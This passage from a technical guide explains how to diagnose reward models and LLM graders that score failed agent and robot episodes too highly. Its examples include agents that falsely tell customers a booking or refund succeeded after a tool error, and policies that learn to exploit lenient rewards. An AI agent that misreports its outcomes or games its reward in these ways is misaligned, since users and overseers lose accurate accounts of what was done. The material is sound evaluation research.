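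Other remedies helped even less. Letting a grader reason for longer raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model tested this way and 0.4 points for the strongest. A majority vote among three top graders beat the best single grader by only about a point, because the three tended to misjudge the same episodes. So if several graders all pass a failure, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

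Rewriting the grader's instructions is another option and takes fewer resources. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise a generic rubric. In each round, the model received episodes that the current rubric had misjudged, along with their true outcomes, and described what evidence should have decided the verdict. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the true outcomes on a separate set of episodes. For customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the final rubric requires, among other things, that the agent carries out the user's request and that the user confirms it.

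False passes fell from 9 (17.3%) to 6 (11.5%) on 52 failed τ-bench episodes. This is a reduction of one third, though the paper describes it as about half as many. False passes fell only from 23 to 22 on 47 failed episodes from WebShop, a simulated online shop.

These counts are too small to show that the new rubric is better. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three τ-bench episodes, and the new one was right each time. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either rubric, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The grader was also weak. It was the same 7-billion-parameter model that had produced the episodes, and under either rubric it passed only 2 of the 10 successful τ-bench episodes (20%). With the generic rubric it also passed 17% of the failures, so it did little better than passing episodes at random.

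### Accuracy by type of failure

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scorers prefer the better of two episodes on the same task, which is a test of the sign of the score gap. Its benchmark has 1,171 pairs of episodes from agents that use software tools. About 70% of the episodes came from ordinary runs, 22% were perturbed versions of existing episodes, and 8% had errors injected by rules.

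A panel of language models decided which episode in each pair was better. People checked a sample of 291 pairs, and two annotators' choices agreed well. However, the published agreement figures don't compare the annotators with the panel, so they don't directly measure how often the panel's labels are right.

The benchmark groups its pairs by the situation the agent faced. Guessing would score 50%:

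| Scorer | Hard planning over several turns | Recovering from errors | Refusing unsafe requests | Tools irrelevant or unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, Qwen3 version (reward model) | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-Plus (LLM grader) | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 (LLM grader) | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% |

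No scorer averaged more than 70% across the benchmark, so even the best often gave the worse episode the higher score. But many of these pairs are close in quality, and the worse episode isn't always a complete failure. An investigator comparing a serious failure with a clearly good episode may find that the scorer ranks the two correctly more often.

The differences between columns matter more than the averages. GPT-5 recognised proper refusals better than any other scorer but did no better than guessing on hard planning. The reward models were close to guessing on refusals, but with only 51 such pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. A scorer that does well on a general benchmark may therefore be useless for the failure being investigated.

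Wang and colleagues also read the scorers' mistakes and found recurring patterns, but did not measure how common each was. Scorers often favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They gave credit for retrying after an error even when the agent only repeated the failed call. If a user changed a request midway, for example from a Friday flight to a Saturday one, weaker scorers tended to favour an agent that competently completed the original request. In long conversations, a series of helpful, harmless turns could lead scorers to overlook an unsafe act at the end.

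### Robot reward models that mistake progress for success

Reward models for robots usually receive a video and an instruction, and estimate progress on the task after each frame. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of them with human evaluators on videos from RoboArena, a project in which several robot policies attempt the same task and a person scores each attempt from 0 to 100. On pick-and-place tasks, the reward models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of videos in the same order as people did. On tasks that required a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, this fell to between 52% and 62%.

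In one video, a robot was told to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate. Some landed beside the plate, but two of the three reward models kept raising their estimates as the robot poured. In another, the robot was told to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models gave high scores.

The way developers train such models makes this error easy to understand. One of the three, ReWiND, learns from successful demonstrations by minimising

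$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(r_t - \tfrac{t}{T}\big)^2 + \big(r_t^-\big)^2\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward at frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames, and $r_t^-$ is the prediction for an artificially altered video that stands in for a failure. The target for a successful video is just the share of its frames that have passed. At frame 40 of 50, the target is 0.8. If the arm is in the same position when nuts miss the plate, a model that has learned to read progress from the arm's movement will still predict about 0.8.

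*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for separating real success from signs that usually accompany it. Its 1,117 videos of real robots cover four situations: the robot moves but has no effect, it breaks a condition such as the correct destination, it achieves something and then undoes it, or the video lacks the camera view needed to judge success. Among the 27 scorers tested, the best final scores ranked whole episodes well enough to select good ones, but the frame-by-frame scores followed the usual course of the task more closely than the actual state of the objects. RoboReward, a model that grades episodes from 1 to 5, was good at filtering completed episodes but the worst at noticing when a robot undid its own progress.

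To compute the score gap, an investigator has to combine the frame scores as the training code did, because using only the final score can give a very different result. Suppose a robot carries a cup for 45 frames and then drops it, and a perfect reward model gives $t/50$ at each frame $t$ before the drop and 0 for the last five frames. The final score is 0, compared with 1 for a success. But if training added up the scores of all the frames, the failure's total was 20.7 and the success's was 25.5. The failure therefore received 81% as much reward as the success, even though the score fell to 0 as soon as the cup dropped.

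In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared several scorers as failure detectors on seven tasks, including folding a towel and stirring a pot. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a detector misses failures and when it flags successes. Their own model, Robometer, averaged 0.81, RoboReward 0.74, GPT-5 mini 0.33 and a model called VLAC 0.16. VLAC scored exactly 0 on five of the seven tasks, so it correctly flagged no failures there. Because missed failures and false alarms can produce the same intermediate score, an investigator re-scoring failures needs the two error rates separately.

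### Why failed episodes score well

**Few failures in training.** The best evidence that this causes leniency comes from experiments that changed the training data. Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer with different methods and data, and measured how much higher the final reward was for successful episodes than for failed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Simulated robot arm | Real robots, new settings |
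|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Also comparing pairs of videos, but without failed episodes | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Comparing pairs, with failed episodes included | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Adding failures widened the gap in both settings. In the simulation it also more than doubled the number of training episodes, so some of the gain there could come from the extra data. On real robots, the change in method accounted for twice as much of the improvement as the failed episodes did. Without real failures, the comparisons relied on substitutes, such as videos played partly in reverse or paired with the wrong instruction. Leniency therefore comes partly from a shortage of failures and partly from training a model only to estimate progress.

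The standard test for these models checks whether scores rise steadily during a successful video, and it would not have revealed the problem. On the real robots, all three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1 on that test, although one separated successes from failures four times as well as another.

Tian and colleagues tested the same explanation without any retraining. They used GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress, and added examples of failure to the prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made almost no difference. Videos of real failures raised agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On pouring and tool use, agreement rose only when the examples also included a reward for every frame, and the gain was about 10%. The researchers got those rewards by sampling ten sets of scores from GVL and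 keeping one that ranked a pair of episodes the same way people had.

All the examples in this experiment showed failures. Videos of successful attempts at the same task might also have helped, by showing the model what the task looks like, so part of the gain may not depend on the examples being failures.

Examples can also make a grader worse. When Quinn and colleagues added four labelled episodes to the generic rubric, false passes on τ-bench rose from 9 to 17 of 52. They think the examples made the grader too likely to pass fluent episodes.

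Agents often claim success at the end of a failed episode. In one airline episode from Quinn and colleagues, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", and the agent then told the customer that the flight was booked. The grader with the generic rubric passed the episode with high confidence.

Sun and colleagues showed that graders depend heavily on the agent's text. When they removed the agent's reasoning and actions and left only the screenshots, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the grader received altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than the 6% to 9% that changed when they repeated the same grading with random sampling. On the hard episodes, graders were worst at catching failures in which the agent had misread the screen, and better at catching planning mistakes, which are visible in the text.

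The researchers conclude that a confident closing claim misleads the graders. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't isolate the claim's effect. Removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so the text helped on balance. A direct test would compare two versions of an episode that differ only in the closing claim, for example "the flight is booked" and "the booking failed".

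A scorer can't check evidence missing from the transcript or camera view, such as a database it has no access to or an object hidden behind the robot's arm. None of the 27 scorers in the survey by Liang and colleagues signalled when the decisive camera view was missing. A score for such an episode therefore looks the same as a well-founded one, so the investigator has to check whether the scorer could see the evidence.

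It is less clear how much of the leniency comes from missing evidence. Tian and colleagues argue that a lack of information about touch, force and sound doesn't explain why robot reward models fail, because people judged the same behaviour accurately without it. In the airline episode, the grader gave a pass even though the transcript included the tool's error message. A correct verdict requires the missing evidence, but these cases suggest that providing it won't always be enough.

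Two of the studies found more errors on long episodes. Sun and colleagues tested eight graders on OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks that has its own checking programs. For episodes of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the false-pass rate rose from 20% to 37%. In the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, accuracy dropped sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several scorers did worse than guessing. Few pairs of episodes can have been that long, because the longest single episode was just under 30,000 tokens. Accuracy declined more steeply for LLM graders, which read both episodes at once, than for reward models that scored each episode separately.

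On τ-bench, however, Quinn and colleagues found no false passes among the 17 longest failures, while the generic rubric passed 5 of the 18 shortest. This is evidence against length as a general cause of false passes, although the sample is small.

Long episodes also tend to involve harder tasks, and more of the evidence lies outside the last few screenshots. Sun and colleagues suggest that five screenshots are too few to confirm that a long task was completed, but when they varied the number from one to sixteen on their own benchmark, accuracy showed no trend. None of these studies lengthened an episode while keeping everything else the same, so it is uncertain whether length itself causes the errors.

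### Evaluators are not always training rewards

Most of these studies tested scorers on episodes from policies trained without those scorers. If such a scorer passes a failed episode, this reveals a weakness in the scorer but doesn't explain why the policy failed.

The measured rates may also be too low for a scorer that supplies the training reward. Training favors behavior that the scorer overrates, and the episodes in OSReward had not gone through that selection.

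Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A developer may therefore train with a cheap grader, and many cheap graders are lenient. Re-scoring the failures with a more expensive, stricter model could then be misleadingly reassuring.

In a rare test of robot reward models as the actual training reward, Liang and colleagues trained a robot arm with reinforcement learning, once with rewards from RoboReward and once with rewards from Robometer. On a single-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, it stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer.

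RoboReward frequently gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. It also determined when an attempt was finished, so each of these errors rewarded the wrong action and ended the attempt early. The survey by Liang and colleagues cites a similar result from CriticHack, a study in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase successes and wrong-object failures at the same time. A rising success rate therefore doesn't rule out that training is also reinforcing a particular failure.

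If the robot trained with RoboReward acted on the wrong object, re-scoring the episode with RoboReward would often give the maximum score, which correctly suggests that the reward caused the failure. A more accurate scorer would give the same episode a low score, which wrongly suggests that the robot's learning was at fault.

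## Testing whether a particular score can be trusted

A reward model's score does not show how reliable it is (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, 2026), so an investigator has to run further checks. The first three checks described here need no new human labels, so it makes sense to start with them.

In the refund example, the reward model gave the false claim 1.8 and the best-scoring honest reply 1.1, a score gap of +0.7.

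### Distance from the training data

A reward model turns text into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, before it computes a score. If the failure's representation is unlike those of the training examples, the score is an extrapolation.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure this unfamiliarity with a pessimism score:

1. Freeze the reward model and choose one of its layers. Call that layer's output for prompt $x$ and reply $y$ the target, $T(x,y)$.
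2. Train a second, usually smaller network $P_\theta$ to predict the target from the same text, using only typical replies.
3. For a new reply, compute the squared prediction error, $\alpha(x,y) = \lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$.

The second network predicts well only on text like its training examples, so a large error indicates that a reply is unlike those examples. Yu and colleagues put the errors and rewards on a common scale and choose the reply with the highest $r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$, where $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

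They tested this with a small language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, followed by the percentage at 512:

| Test set | Reward model alone | Pessimism score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
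| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The second network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. On the other two test sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000. The answer also lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers, so a high pessimism score isn't proof of reward hacking.

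Larger versions of the second network predicted the target more closely but detected unusual answers less well, probably because they could predict the target for those answers too. The choice of target also matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representation with the output of a random network, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%.

For a diagnosis, the best source of typical replies is the reward model's own preference data. Yu and colleagues used the policy's replies instead, which is risky here because lies will count as typical if the policy already lies often. The investigator can report where each reply's error ranks among the errors for training replies that the second network hasn't seen. Suppose the false refund claim is at the 96th percentile and the honest reply is at the 98th. Both are unusual because the training conversations contained no tool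 errors, so neither score can be trusted much.

Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, compares a representation $s$ with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of typical ones:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an independent one has a standard deviation of 0.1. A reply 0.5 above average on only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary, while a reply 0.5 above average on only the second has a distance of 5. If typical representations follow a normal distribution, the corresponding p-values are 0.88 and about 0.000004.

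Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that this distance separated replies GPT-4 had labelled as hacked from normal ones. This worked in a reward model they had trained to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, but in a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. An investigator with an ordinary reward model therefore can't use their threshold of p < 0.01.

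Both measures apply to single replies, but the diagnosis depends on the gap between two replies' scores. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes both replies as input and estimates this gap, along with an uncertainty that increases the further the pair is from the training pairs. The uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks than on data similar to the training set, and the model ranked pairs wrongly more often when its uncertainty was high. Because this method requires training a new model, the uncertainty indicates how well the preference data cover the pair, but the original reward model could still behave differently.

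A short distance does not make a score right. A reward model that overvalues long answers will do so on familiar text too.

### Retraining the reward model

Unfamiliar text may still get the right score. The investigator can check whether the preference data determine the sign of the gap by training several more reward models in the same way and comparing their gaps.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes how to train several reward models from the same pretrained language model, each with a new, randomly initialised final layer. For each model, every comparison in the preference data gets a random weight of 2 or 0, so each model learns from a different half of the data. Training on identical data instead isolates the effect of the random seed. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes a version that needs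 less compute. Researchers fine-tuned one model for 51 hours, froze everything except the final layer, and trained ten new final layers in 7 hours. Comparing the ten models can't reveal errors in the frozen layers, because all ten share them.

The investigator should compare the models' gaps rather than their raw scores, because each model's scores have an arbitrary offset. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate uncertainty, including ensembles (groups of models) and dropout, and found none that was best everywhere. The choice of starting model had more influence, and larger models tended to be more overconfident.

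Suppose five retrained models each score the false refund claim and the same honest reply, and the claim's score minus the reply's is 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. The mean gap is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.48, and the standard error is 0.48/√5, or about 0.2. With only five models, a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

The reward model used in training therefore rewarded the lie, but the preference data do not clearly support this. Its gap of 0.7 is about one standard deviation above the mean, so the original model is not an outlier. The developers should collect comparisons from conversations with tool errors, because another reward model trained on the old data could easily favour the lie again. If all five gaps had been near 0.7, the fault would probably have been in the data or the pretrained model, while an unlucky seed would have been a more likely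 explanation if they had all been near −0.5.

Five models also give a poor estimate of the spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates a relative error of about 71% for the variance. In the refund example, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Disagreement among retrained models is informative, but they can agree and all be wrong, as researchers learned when they tried to use ensembles to prevent reward hacking. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When they picked the best of many replies, scoring each reply by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its mean score minus a penalty for variance, prevented the usual decline in quality.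 The mean alone did not prevent it when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, even the first two methods needed a small additional penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion the same year, using human preferences where Coste and colleagues had used synthetic labels. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to produce 25 reward models. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one model gave a reply the highest score in a set, models from the same pretrained copy also scored that reply too high, while models from other copies scored it significantly lower.

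Ensembles built from different pretrained copies worked better, but the models in them still shared some errors. After training against one such ensemble, a policy wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data had that format. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models in an ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

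*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains mathematically why a shared base makes agreement less informative. If a base $B$ gives each fine-tuned model a probability $q_B$ of misjudging a particular case, the chance that all $k$ models misjudge it is

$$\mathbb{E}_B[q_B^k] \ \text{with one shared base, and} \ (\mathbb{E}_B[q_B])^k \ \text{with separate bases.}$$

Models that share a base are at least as likely to all be wrong as models with separate bases. Suppose models built on half of all possible bases make an error 90% of the time, and models built on the other half make it 10% of the time. Five models with separate bases will all be wrong in about 3% of cases, but five with a shared base will all be wrong in about 30%. Further fine-tuning generally can't remove a blind spot that comes from the base.

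More preference data may not remove it either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models with identical data and settings, and found that biases from the base models were durable. If possible, an investigator should therefore include at least one retrained model with a different base.

An outside investigator usually can't retrain an LLM grader, so the nearest equivalent is a panel of other graders, but their errors overlap too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading graders from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. At a correlation of 0.42, averaging five graders reduces noise only as much as averaging about 1.9 independent ones, by the standard formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of graders and $\rho$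 is the correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that if all the graders consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect.

### Rewording and length matching

Retraining changes the network but not the text. Rewording the two replies and scoring them again with the same network tests whether the gap between their scores depends on incidental features of the replies.

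*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models with 28 kinds of edit that should not change which reply is better, such as paraphrasing or putting spaces around punctuation. It mostly compared rankings, because even a harmless edit can justify a slightly different score. For example, quotation marks around a reply make it a little uglier, but if both replies get them, the better one should still score higher.

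For a reward model trained in the usual way, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 86.6% to 65.9% across all the edits. Paraphrasing alone lowered it by only 4.9 points, so a reward model that passes a paraphrase test may still be fragile. In one set of mathematics problems, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The same swap is worth trying when the honest and dishonest replies under investigation consistently differ in format.

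For a robot episode, the investigator can keep the video fixed and reword the instruction. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, did this for 2,390 episodes, with about nine rewordings each. They counted how often one wording led to a failing score (1 or 2 out of 5) and another to a passing score (4 or 5) for the same episode:

| Scorer | Synonyms | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
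|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 9% |

Rewording can also change the meaning by accident. Jeung and colleagues had three language models check every candidate rewording and discarded any that at least one model flagged. In a sample of 210, this check caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that people considered inaccurate. An investigator with only a dozen rewordings can have people check them all.

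A stable score can still be wrong. RoboReward was the most stable model in this test, which used episodes from its own developers' benchmark, but in the robot-arm experiment by Liang and colleagues it frequently gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object.

Length needs a separate test because honest replies to a tool error tend to be longer. Suppose the false refund claim has 15 words and the honest reply has 40. The investigator writes a 40-word false claim and a 15-word honest reply, then compares replies of equal length. If the false claim scores 0.6 higher in the short pair and 0.8 higher in the long pair, and five rewordings give gaps between 0.5 and 0.9 in the same direction, the original reward model's higher score for the lie doesn't depend on length or phrasing.

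If the sign changes, the original result still holds for the wording the policy used. The reward may have taught the policy to lie in that style.

### Known-answer controls

Controls are episodes that resemble the failure and for which people have already decided the right answer. They can reveal errors that every retrained model shares and that remain after every rewording.

The controls need to include the same difficulty as the failure. For the refund case, the investigator could collect 40 conversations in which some tool failed, perhaps while changing an address or booking a delivery. Each conversation has two alternative replies, one honest and one falsely claiming success, and people confirm that the honest one is better. Another 40 conversations, in which the tool worked, test whether the reward model can judge customer service at all.

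Suppose the reward model ranks 38 of 40 pairs correctly when the tool worked but only 9 of 40 when it failed. Random guessing would produce 31 or more errors out of 40 less than 0.1% of the time. The reward model therefore systematically ranks false claims of success too high after tool errors, as it did in the refund case. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 59% would have hidden this difference.

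Controls can also be used to convert a gap into a probability that the ranking is right. *WildReward* (2026) fitted the curve $\sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$ to half of a set of labelled pairs and tested it on the other half, where the predicted confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points.

Such a curve is valid only for pairs like those used to fit it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.7 means a 67% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring reply. This might be accurate for conversations where the tool worked, but in the refund case it would mean that about two-thirds of people would prefer the dishonest reply.

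A reward model can pass a few controls and still be unreliable. If it makes no errors on 30 controls, its true error rate could still be about 10%. Controls can also fail to reveal the cause if they match the failure's topic but lack the feature that earned the points, such as a made-up confirmation number.

### A fresh human judgement

Finally, several new human judges should compare the failure with the acceptable reply, in random order and without seeing the scores. The person who labelled it a failure when the investigation began may have read only a complaint, or may have known about the score. The new judges need the full record, including the tool's error message, because without it the false claim looks like the better reply.

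Judges may disagree, so the investigator should record each judge's choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists disagreement among human raters as one possible reason automated judges seem to make the same mistakes. If people split three to two on a pair, a small gap between the reward scores in either direction is reasonable, and the pair isn't evidence that the reward is wrong.

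If all five judges prefer the honest refund reply, the reward model's ranking is wrong, however stable it was under rewording. The finding that the reward favoured the lie still holds, because the policy learned from the reward model's scores and not from these judges.

### Why averaging or repairing the reward model changes the question

If five retrained reward models disagree, averaging their scores may give a better estimate of quality, but the average is the score of a different reward from the one used in training.

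Hahami and colleagues show that the usual ways of combining an ensemble correspond to different assumptions about uncertainty, and each produces its own effective reward. Suppose all five retrained models give the honest refund reply 1.0, so their scores for the false claim are 1.9, 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7:

| Rule | False claim | Honest reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 1.8 | 1.1 | +0.7 |
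| Mean of the five | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.97 | 1.0 | −0.03 |
| Lowest of the five | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Only the first row shows what training encouraged. An investigator who reported the last row would wrongly conclude that the reward had discouraged the lie, and would look for the fault in the agent's learning. The combined score would be right only if the developers had trained the agent with that ensemble and that rule.

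Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the accuracy lost to edits on conversational prompts. An investigator can use a repaired model to learn what future training would encourage, but not to explain behaviour that the old model rewarded. Subtracting the pessimism score also creates a new reward, so an investigator diagnosing a failure should report the adjusted score beside the original.

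### What to report

Some conclusions may still be possible when an item is missing. Without the original scorer, people can still judge the behaviour, but they can't tell what training encouraged. If the human labels are missing, the gap still shows which behaviour the reward favoured, but not whether that behaviour deserved a higher score.

| Item | What to report | Refund example | When to give no verdict |
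|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer version | Weights, settings and input format, and whether the replay reproduced recorded rewards | Original reward model; recorded rewards reproduced | On what training encouraged, if only a substitute scorer is available |
| Baseline | The acceptable episode and the reason for choosing it | Best-scoring of three honest replies to the same tool error | If no acceptable episode faced the same obstacle |
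| Score gap | The total and each component | +0.7 from the reward model, 0 from the database check | If a missing component could reverse the sign |
| Noise | Separate ranges for repeated scoring, rewording and retraining | No change on repetition; +0.5 to +0.9 when reworded; mean of 0.2 ± 0.2 when retrained | On what the reward favours, if repeated scoring leaves the sign unclear; on what the preference data imply, if retraining does |
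| Distance from training data | Percentiles for both replies | 96th and 98th | On quality, if either reply is far away and there are no human labels |
| Human label | Each judge's choice, and the results on controls | Five of five prefer the honest reply; 31 errors on 40 tool-failure controls | On whether the score is wrong, if the judges are split |
| Conclusion | Separate verdicts on what the reward favoured, whether it was right, and what the data imply | The reward favoured the lie and was wrong to; no verdict on what the preference data imply | On any of the three that lacks its own evidence |
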